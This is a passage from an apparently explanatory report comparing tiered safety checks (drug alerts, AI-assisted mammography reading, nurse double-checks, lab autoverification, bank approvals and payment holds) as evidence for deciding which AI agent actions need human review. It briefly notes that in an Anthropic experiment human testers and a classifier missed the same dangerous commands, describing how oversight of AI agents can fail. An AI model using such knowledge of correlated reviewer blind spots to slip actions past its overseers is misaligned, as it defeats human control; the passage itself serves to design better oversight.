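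A hospital also has to decide which drug interactions are serious enough to block, and hospitals disagree. *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions* (Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2018) compared five electronic record systems at hospitals in the United States, Britain, Belgium and South Korea. It started from a list of 15 interactions that experts had said should always produce a warning. The two American systems had alerts for all 15, the British and Korean systems for 11, and the Belgian one for nine. Only the American and British systems used hard stops.

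Different systems could put the same pair of drugs in very different tiers. The Belgian database classed rifampin (an antibiotic) with atazanavir (an HIV drug) as contraindicated, its most severe level. The American systems put the pair in their lowest tier, which showed the doctor information without interrupting. Between 2009 and 2011, one American system moved the combination of simvastatin (a cholesterol drug) and ketoconazole (an antifungal) from information only to an alert that doctors could override, and then to a hard stop.

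At least some of these hospitals must have been sorting wrongly. This is worrying for anyone sorting the actions of AI agents, because drug interactions are a narrower subject that specialists have studied for decades. The disagreement also weakens the case for blocking everything a database lists as severe, since a mistaken hard stop can delay treatment.

Clinicians overrode 57% to 83% of the interruptive alerts for these high-priority interactions. In four of the five systems, most of the overrides involved statins, such as simvastatin, combined with drugs that slow their breakdown. When overrides are this concentrated, a hospital can start by reviewing a few rules. Its pharmacists could check whether the statin alerts are too broad or whether clinicians are wrong to override them.

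*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a specialist hospital that uses three levels of check.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory** | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| **Warning** | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| **Reminder** | 52,146 | 0.99% |

The strictest level stopped almost everything, and clinicians ignored nearly all the reminders. But the warnings stopped about 37,000 prescriptions and the mandatory level only about 3,300, because the hospital used warnings 20 times as often. The warnings mostly dealt with doses and quantities, which are probably easier to correct than the choice of drug. These figures can't separate the effect of a level from the kind of problem the hospital assigned to it. Prescriptions for unapproved or doubtful uses went through more often after the hospital downgraded the alerts for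 them to reminders, which suggests that the level itself mattered. The evaluation counted stopped prescriptions, not injuries to patients, so the 0.99% is a problem only if some of the ignored reminders were important.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Sorting by drug pair treats every patient who takes the pair alike. Software that learns from patient records could use a patient's age, test results and history to alert the doctor only when the order looks wrong for that person. This corresponds to estimating p × L for each action instead of using a fixed list.

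*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies of such methods in hospitals. The share of alerts that were correct ranged from 9% to 100%. Only two of the ten systems were in use in a hospital. Nobody had tested any of them on data from a different institution, where a model trained on one hospital's practices may do badly.

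*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes the use of MedAware, a commercial product, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescribing. If that means eight times as many changes per alert, the total number of changes fell to about a twelfth. That may be an excellent result if the old changes were mostly needless, but the total would also have fallen if MedAware had hidden many useful alerts.

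At two academic medical centres in Boston, the same product generated 10,668 alerts. The existing software would not have produced 68.2% of them. Reviewers checked a sample against patients' charts and judged 79.7% of the sample clinically valid. This suggests that the product finds mistakes that fixed rules miss, so a hospital might do better to use it alongside its most important rules than to replace them. Neither set of figures measures how many dangerous orders passed without any alert.

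Some researchers have trained models to predict which alerts doctors will override, so that the software can hide them. Such a model would copy doctors' mistakes as well as their good judgement, so if they routinely dismissed an important warning, it would learn to hide that warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* makes this criticism and describes another approach for allergy alerts, which looks for evidence that the patient has already taken the drug safely. This is a much better reason to hide an alert than doctors' habit of dismissing it, because it is based on facts about the patient.

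### What happened to patients

Few studies of drug alerts measure harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 11 of the 69 reported what happened to patients. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or fewer serious drug reactions, and two found no significant difference. Of the remaining two, one was the trial of the nearly hard stop, and the other found a rise in infections after surgery, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

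Studies with weaker designs found improvement more often. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 studies that compared different time periods, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials. Only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes. The review covers all kinds of drug alert, so it is stronger evidence that alerts can help than that using tiers helps.

The strongest test of a more selective standard is a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024. Its software alerted doctors only to drug interactions that were high-risk in intensive care. All nine units adopted it in random order, so researchers could compare units that had it with units still waiting. The trial covered 9,887 patients and counted the high-risk combinations they actually received, a measure closer to harm than how doctors responded to alerts. After adjustment, these combinations fell by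 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* adds that doctors monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. A shorter stay matters to patients, though many things besides drug interactions affect how long they stay.

The trial supports showing doctors only the alerts that matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the others. Five of the nine units already had interaction alerts. In the other four, the trial compared a few well-chosen alerts with none, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having alerts.

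## Second readers and second checkers in hospitals

A drug alert usually prompts the doctor who placed an order to reconsider it. For some other decisions, hospitals have a second person check the first person's work. This is expensive, so some hospitals have tried using a second person only for cases that seem to need one. A large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening compared the two approaches.

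### One reader or two for each mammogram

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests. In this report's terms, using two readers for everyone is a strict uniform standard. A missed error is a cancer that the readers pass as normal, and a false stop is the recall of a woman who does not have cancer.

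The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested a tiered alternative at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 (7.2% of the total), and one radiologist read the rest. Mammograms that Transpara failed to score also went to two radiologists, so unsorted cases got the stricter check by default.

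In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) also counted interval cancers, which are those that appear after a clear result, either before the next screening or within two years.

| | Tiered reading with AI | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
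| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Women recalled who had no cancer** | 772 | 765 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Catch rate** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The tiered group needed 44% fewer readings, which saves about 970 hours if a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. The number of false alarms hardly changed.

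The result for missed errors is good, but less so than the catch rates suggest. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the tiered group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. This supports the claim that tiered reading with AI is not much worse than two readers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and reports a 12% reduction, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

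The catch rate is the share of all known cancers that the readers found at screening, and it rose partly because the tiered group had more known cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the tiered group and 93 in the control group. The tiered group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have been discovered within two years otherwise. Finding them early may still save lives, since most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm.

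A perfect reader would not have prevented every interval cancer either. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined 46 earlier scans of a related three-dimensional type from women with interval cancers. They judged 17% clear misses and found no sign of cancer in 41%. The rest had faint signs, some too vague to act on.

### The effect of tiers and the effect of AI help

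MASAI changed several things at once. In the tiered group, one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, but radiologists could see each mammogram's risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, and radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the image themselves. For the riskiest 1% or so, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists in the control group had no risk scores, AI marks or recall instructions of this kind.

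The tiers, the scores, the marks or the instructions could therefore explain the extra cancers detected. To separate their effects, a trial would need at least two more groups. In one, two readers would examine every mammogram with AI help. In the other, the AI score would determine the number of readers, but the readers would not see any of the AI's output.

Other studies suggest that much of the gain came from the help AI gave radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, so there were no tiers. Radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies by how they used AI. Where AI decided how much human reading a mammogram got, detection was almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.02), but this figure is less informative than it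 looks because each study set its threshold to keep detection the same. Where AI marked images during a single reading, detection was 31% higher, but this comes from only two American studies, and the confidence interval runs from 10% lower to 91% higher.

Tiers could still have helped radiologists spot cancers, because people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, and sorting by risk makes cancer more common in one group. In the trial's interim results, which covered about 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 of the mammograms that scored 10, compared with one in 5,000 of those that scored 1 to 7. MASAI's researchers showed radiologists the scores partly because they hoped radiologists would then be readier to suspect cancer in the high-scoring mammograms and less ready to suspect it in the low-scoring ones.

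Radiologists used their own judgment as well as the AI's score, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the AI had put in its extra-high-risk group. This kept false alarms down, but it also makes the results depend on these 16 radiologists, most of whom had more than five years' screening experience. They knew which group each mammogram belonged to. The trial also used only one make of X-ray machine and one AI system, in one part of Sweden.

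MASAI also provides an estimate of mis-sorting, which was hard to find for AI agents. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same shares applied to the 355 cancers in MASAI's control group, about 85 (24%) would have gone to a single reader.

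That rate would be worrying if nobody checked the lower tier, but a radiologist still read each of those mammograms. In the interim results, single readers found 36 of the 244 cancers detected in the tiered group. When the lower tier keeps a reasonable check, the standard can tolerate much more mis-sorting than the earlier formula allows, because the formula assumes mis-sorted actions get no check.

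### A second nurse for each dose

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first one gives it. Many check some doses more strictly than others. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of hospitals required a second check for injected chemotherapy, 85% for drugs given into a vein and 83% for children's doses. Some also required one for particular drugs, such as insulin.

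From April to September 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a second check for 69% of these doses and let the nurse decide for the rest, which included creams, vitamins and some antibiotics. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check then compared what the nurses had given with the patients' charts.

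| | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|
| **Check required and completed** | 3,332 | 72 |
| **Check required but missing or incomplete** | 231 | 71 |
| **Check optional and completed** | 416 | 29 |
| **Check optional and not completed** | 1,161 | 37 |

These rates are high partly because an error was any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, and one dose could have several. About 11% of the doses in the required group had errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm.

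The required check made no detectable difference to errors. After adjustment for the patient, the nurse and the circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with the check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses skipped the required check too rarely for a precise comparison, and the skipped checks were not randomized.

The checks also rarely followed hospital policy, which required the two nurses to check separately, without telling each other the details. They did so for 36 of the 3,563 doses that required it, or 1%. For 92.5%, the first nurse told the second something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The Sydney figures are therefore evidence against shared checks but provide almost no evidence about independent ones.

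Optional checks did better. When nurses chose to ask for one, the odds of an error were 29% lower (95% interval 5% to 46%). Perhaps people check more carefully when someone has a real doubt than when they have to check every dose. Nurses who asked were also less likely to be multitasking. The analysis adjusted for that, but they may have been more careful in other ways that nobody recorded.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding her. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing a day and cost around A$2.7 million a year.

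Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm more than a single check does. According to Patient Safety Solutions, they found 13 studies, only three of them randomised. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with a second check. They found no study in which patients came to less harm.

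In one simulation, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses prepared drugs in a scenario with planted errors. Of the 21 pairs required to double-check, 7 noticed an error, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs that were not. This suggests that a second check can help, but two-thirds of the pairs required to do one still did not notice any errors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, agrees that good studies are scarce, but in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* it argues for keeping independent checks and using them selectively. This is reasonable given the evidence, since almost nobody has tested a really independent check.

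*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 newborn units, seems to support a uniform standard. It compared units that double-checked the preparation of every drug with units that double-checked only high-alert drugs, which are those most likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake.

| Preparation check | Units | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
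| **Every drug** | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| **High-alert drugs only** | 35 | 24 (69%) |
| **None** | 24 | 9 (38%) |

Units that checked nothing reported frequent errors less often than units with tiers, though they should have done worst if checking prevented the errors. A more likely explanation is that units that take errors seriously both record more of them and write specific rules for dangerous drugs. Larger units would also have more errors to report, and the comparison did not adjust for size. The survey is therefore weak evidence against tiers, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of the two designs for medicines.

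### When two checkers make the same mistake

People often assume that a second checker multiplies safety. If each checker misses 20% of errors, both should miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This is correct only if the checkers are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

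Suppose the second nurse sees the first one's answer and half the time accepts it without checking. The rest of the time she checks properly and misses 20% of errors. She then misses 60% of the errors the first nurse missed (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so the pair misses 12% of all errors instead of 4%.

The first nurse may also take less care because she knows someone will check her work. If she misses 40% of errors instead of 20%, the pair does worse than one careful nurse alone.

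| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| **One careful nurse** | 20% |
| **Two nurses, independent** | 4% |
| **Two nurses, the second accepts the first's answer half the time** | 12% |
| **The same, and the first nurse takes less care** | 24% |

These numbers are invented, but nurses in simulations do behave like this. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable at the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still passed it. Checks are also often incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise on giving opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.

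A rule or a signature doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a check recorded as complete can be anything from separate verification to a quick confirmation between colleagues. The reasons it gives for nurses not following the rules include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A strict uniform standard probably makes all of these problems worse, because it requires many more checks.

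Two checkers can also make the same mistakes without any contact, because some errors are hard for anyone to catch. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each misses 35%. Each checker then misses 20% of all errors. Both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 12.25% of the hard ones, or 6.25% overall. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones, perhaps partly for this reason.

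Having the second checker commit to an answer before seeing the first checker's can help keep the two independent. Radiologists in the MASAI trial were asked to read the image before turning on the AI's marks, but they had already seen its risk score, so their reading was only partly independent. A nurse could work out a child's dose from the chart and write it down before looking at the syringe. For an irreversible agent action or a large bank transfer, the approval screen could hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided.

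In the running example, an irreversible action has a 1% chance of causing a $20,000 loss. After one reviewer who misses 20% of errors, the remaining expected loss is $40. An independent second reviewer would reduce that by $32, and one who accepts the first reviewer's answer half the time would reduce it by $16. Even if a check takes 6.4 minutes and costs $6.40, either second reviewer would save more than she costs. For a routine action, the remaining expected loss is only 10 cents, so a second review would cost more than it could save.

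### Automatic release of laboratory results

Hospital laboratories face a similar choice with blood tests. A technologist can look at every result before it goes to the doctor, or software can release the ordinary ones and hold the rest for the technologist to review. Laboratories call the second approach autoverification.

Unlike Transpara, the software usually follows fixed rules that staff can read. Take a potassium test. The software may first confirm that the analyser reported no fault, that its recent quality-control tests were normal, and that the result is within the range it can measure. It then looks for signs of a damaged sample, since red blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium and raise the reading. If all is well so far, it applies three further kinds of rule:

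- A critical limit holds results that could mean immediate danger, such as a very high potassium level.
- A delta check compares the result with the patient's previous one and holds it if the change is implausibly large.
- A consistency check compares results from the same sample. High potassium with very low calcium, for example, can mean that an additive from another tube has contaminated the blood.

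A result that passes every rule goes straight to the patient's record. If it fails any of them, a technologist may repeat the test, inspect the tube or ask for a new blood sample.

Delta and consistency checks flag results that are likely to be wrong, and critical limits flag results that could lead to urgent treatment, so together they cover both parts of p × L. But critical results are also the ones doctors need most quickly. If the potassium level really is dangerous, an hour in a queue could harm the patient more than an occasional false alarm would. A laboratory that holds critical results therefore needs someone to review them at once, or it can immediately warn the doctor that an unconfirmed result needs attention.

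To judge such a system, a laboratory needs to measure the share of results it releases automatically, how long results take to arrive and the share of wrong results it misses. The first two can look excellent when the third is poor. Suppose a laboratory produces 10,000 results a day, of which ten are wrong, and the rules hold 1,500 results, including six of the wrong ones. The laboratory can truthfully say that it releases 85% of results automatically and that more than 99.9% of those are correct, even though the rules missed four of the ten errors.

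Those four are a reason to review everything only if a technologist would have stopped them, and often she couldn't have. If someone swaps the blood samples of two healthy patients, both sets of results look normal, and she has little more information than the software. Barcodes at the bedside would do more to prevent this error than a second review of the results. To find out whether review would catch errors that the rules miss, a laboratory can have technologists review a sample of released results without knowing what the rules decided, then repeat the tests where the technologists and the rules disagree.

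### The three cases compared

| | Mammograms in MASAI | Medicines in Sydney | Laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exempt from the stronger check** | Scores of 1 to 9, which get one reader | Creams, vitamins and some other drugs, which need one nurse | Results that pass every rule |
| **Held for the stronger check** | Scores of 10, which get two readers | 69% of doses, which need two nurses | Critical, inconsistent or technically doubtful results |
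| **Time saved** | 44% of readings | About 6.4 minutes of a second nurse's time per exempt dose | The technologist's review and the wait for it |
| **Errors missed** | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with two readers for everyone | 72 errors per 100 doses with a required second check, 71 without | Mainly wrong results that look normal |
| **Strength of design** | Large randomised trial, but AI help and tiers changed together | Direct observation, without random assignment | Reasoning from the rules, not a measured comparison |

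MASAI provides the strongest evidence, but it sorted mammograms by the chance of cancer, not by how hard a mistake would be to undo. It therefore supports giving more review to cases where a mistake is more likely, but offers little evidence for sorting by reversibility alone.

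## Hard limits, second approvers and waiting periods in finance

Banks also use second approvers, as well as warnings that staff can dismiss, fixed limits, and delays. Their experience is useful because their software handles huge numbers of routine transactions and a few that are very hard to reverse. A bank can reverse a mistaken sale of shares only by buying them back at the market price, and it can recover a mistaken payment only if the recipient returns it or a court orders the recipient to. Regulators and courts also publish detailed accounts of failures, which can show how a check fails but not how often, because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong.

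### A $58 million sale entered as $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets tried to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA oversees conduct in markets, and the PRA oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute.

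The order form had one box for the sale's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million, the intended value in dollars, in the units box. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was more than 7,600 times too large. The trader then checked a field that normally displays the order's value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen had the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

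At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, displayed 18 lines at a time. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard stops and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could dismiss all the soft warnings without scrolling, and chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". One soft warning concerned the order's total value, which was above a $100 million limit. Because the data feed was down, the message stated only that the software could not find the total. A final window showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

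| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stops in the order form's software cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| **All orders** | **349** | **$444 billion** |

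(The parts don't quite add up to the total because of rounding.) The values are what the trader had ordered. The firm sold much less, $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, because the trading system was splitting each order into small pieces to sell over the day. An index of European shares fell by more than 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

### The missing limit

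The hard stops applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion per company, and the orders for 291 of the 349 companies, worth about $196 billion, stayed under both limits. No hard stop applied to the total, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, which stood at $4 billion in May 2022. The FCA concludes that a limit of this kind would have cancelled the whole order. The same gap lets someone pay out $57 as three refunds of $19, though here nobody was trying to exploit it.

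A limit of $4 billion is 69 times the sale the trader intended, and the order entered was 111 times the limit. The limit could therefore have let through almost any normal order and still stopped this one. Hard stops are much more difficult to use in hospitals, because a dangerous drug combination and a necessary one can look identical in the ordering software. When a typing error makes an order thousands of times too large, a crude limit easily separates it from correct orders, and hardly anyone has to wait for an exception.

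The firm added the $4 billion limit 11 days later and cut the limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. It also tightened a control that suspended sales when a share price moved too far. Staff had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

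Both regulators criticise the design of the warning window, which was plainly bad. It mixed hard stops with soft warnings and hid 693 of the 711 lines. But a better window might not have stopped the order. A correct $58 million order would have been well under the soft limits on value, so a screen full of value warnings was itself a sign that something was wrong. The trader also clicked OK on the last window, which was short and showed the $196 billion total.

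Two other teams were supposed to notice trouble while the shares were being sold. One was on scheduled leave and had handed its work to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. Its staff were busy phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

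An earlier mistake at the same firm, like the nearly hard stop on warfarin, shows that harm can come after a hard stop has worked, so someone needs to follow it up. According to the PRA, in May 2018 a client wanted to move a large shareholding to the firm, which meant booking a purchase and a matching sale at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both because each was above its limit of €20 million for a single order. Staff saw that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. They didn't see that the exchange had also rejected the sale until after the market closed. The firm had bought two million shares without selling any, and lost $2.7 million.

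### Three approvals for a payment nobody intended

A second approver might have stopped the Citigroup trader, who acted alone, but extra approvers don't always catch mistakes. In August 2020, three people at Citibank, another part of Citigroup, approved a payment that sent out about $894 million by mistake.

*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes a transaction Citibank handled on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon was paying interest to all its lenders while five of them exchanged their part of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. Staff then had to direct the principal (the amount still owed, excluding interest) to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

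Citibank called its approval procedure "six-eye" because it involved three people. One person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The payment software, Flexcube, sent payments to outside parties by default. To send the principal to an internal account instead, staff had to enter that account in three separate fields, but all three people thought one field was enough. As a result, Flexcube sent the lenders the interest and, from Citibank's own money, the entire principal.

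A fourth approver with the same understanding of Flexcube would have approved the payment too. Like the paired nurses in hospitals, these reviewers were not independent, but here the cause was a mistaken belief they shared about the correct procedure. Each could have carefully compared the entries with that procedure, without deferring to the others, and found no fault.

A useful extra check would not have depended on anyone's understanding of the payment screen. Revlon had sent Citibank enough money to cover the interest, so software could have compared that sum with the total about to leave the bank and stopped the payment if the total was far larger. This is the same kind of limit that the trading desk lacked.

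### Getting the money back

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. Investors thought Revlon was insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of its face value, so lenders had a strong reason to keep a full repayment.

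In February 2021 the trial court ruled that the lenders could keep the money. Under New York law, a lender that receives a mistaken payment of a debt it is owed can sometimes treat the debt as settled. The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice that the payment was a mistake and because they were not yet entitled to repayment, as the loan was not due until three years after the payment. All but one of the firms managing the lenders' money had already authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's running record of the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

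Some of the payment came back because the recipients chose to return it. Two courts disagreed about whether the rest could be recovered, and the dispute lasted 28 months. Anyone sorting payments into tiers should probably treat a payment as irreversible if undoing it depends on the recipient's goodwill or on a judge.

### Sagan's argument against redundancy

Adding checkers is a form of redundancy, which means having spare parts or people in case one fails. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, his paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned of three ways extra guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce.

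- Extra people can add a shared cause of failure, one that defeats all of them together. Every additional guard is another person who might be secretly working with the attackers, and one such insider could defeat the whole force.
- People do less when they know that others are also responsible. Sagan calls this social shirking.
- People who feel safer take greater risks. The managers of a heavily guarded site might, for instance, accept weaker locks.

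The Revlon payment fits the first of these well. The desk that received 284 alerts and did nothing could be an example of the second, but it was also short-staffed and unfamiliar with the work. It is often hard to tell afterwards which explanation applies. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the reviewers relied on each other. They could also have checked carefully but worked from the same faulty documents.

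Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates failures in which one part's failure causes another's from failures in which something outside affects both. The two kinds need different remedies. Hiding the first approver's decision from the second helps only if the second tends to copy it. It would not have helped with the Revlon payment, because all three people would have made the same mistake separately. In that situation the second approver needs different information, such as the total leaving the bank.

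### The reply from defenders of two-person control

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same journal issue with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). He accepts that guards affect each other's performance, and adds other reasons why more guards could be worse, such as longer shifts and rushed background checks. But he points out that Sagan had assumed the strength of these effects, and that nobody had published data on it.

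In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes everyone 15 percentage points less effective. With six guards, everyone's effectiveness is zero. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a percentage of its previous value, 15% in one version and 5% in another. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

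| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of what is left | Each loses 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the proportional versions more plausible, since experienced organisations guard many sites with large forces and presumably don't think their guards are useless. At the top of the table, which matters most for approvals, a second person helps under all three assumptions, even Sagan's. A third makes things slightly worse under Sagan's and helps by a few points under the others. But these figures assume that guards fail independently, so they don't apply to a mistake like the one in Flexcube, where a second or third person adds nothing.

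Bunn also argues that a larger guard force makes possible a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone at a point where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Such rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. Sagan is right that more guards mean more chances of hiring a traitor, but under the rule a traitor needs an accomplice.

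This is also a good reason for banks to keep second approvers. If one clerk in 1,000 would steal, and the bank pairs clerks at random, both clerks would be willing to steal in about one pair in a million. Thieves who can choose their partners will find a willing one more often. Shared misunderstandings among honest people are much more common than shared plans to steal, so two-person control probably prevents fraud far better than it prevents mistakes. The mistaken Revlon payment is therefore weak evidence against using two-person control to prevent fraud.

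Later work has not settled how large Sagan's effects are. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Like the models above, the simulation depends on assumptions about how people behave. Yellman contends that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn recommends measuring the effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold, but he acknowledges that guards know when a test is happening, which may hide any shirking. An organisation could avoid this problem by planting bad requests in an approval queue and comparing how often one, two or three reviewers let them through.

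### Waiting as a check

People noticed both mistakes soon after they happened. The Citigroup trader found the error 11 minutes after clicking through the warnings, when a different screen showed the desk's holdings moving fast in the wrong direction. A waiting period can therefore catch errors even if the reviewer is no more careful, because it gives people time to see information they didn't have when they approved the action.

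The trading system created a waiting period by accident. It spread the sales over the day to get a better price, so the firm had sold only about 0.7% of the $189 billion that reached it by the time the trader cancelled. Suspensions also helped limit the sales. If the system had placed all the sales at once, cancelling after 11 minutes would have been far too late.

An overnight hold might also have prevented the Revlon loss. The delay would have done little harm, because most of the lenders were not due any interest that day and Revlon was paying them early for administrative convenience. But Citibank noticed the problem after the money had left, so a hold would have worked only if staff had checked pending payments as closely as completed ones and had seen the full amount.

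Waiting is a poor check for most ordinary transactions, because a day's delay always does some harm and seldom reveals anything. A bank that wants to use waiting periods has to choose which payments to hold.

### Holding suspicious payments in the UK

UK law has allowed banks to make that choice for suspected fraud since 30 October 2024. The rule is mainly for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. A confirmation screen is a weak defence against this because the criminal has already deceived the person answering it. Asking the victim again adds little, as would asking a second approver who has the same misunderstanding.

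In most cases a bank must get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. The new rule lets the sender's bank take up to 72 more hours, according to the government's explanatory memorandum, which Better Regulation reproduces. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) and Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) set out the conditions:

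- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the person paying.
- It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.
- It must need the time to make enquiries with the customer or another relevant party.
- The delay must last no longer than necessary.

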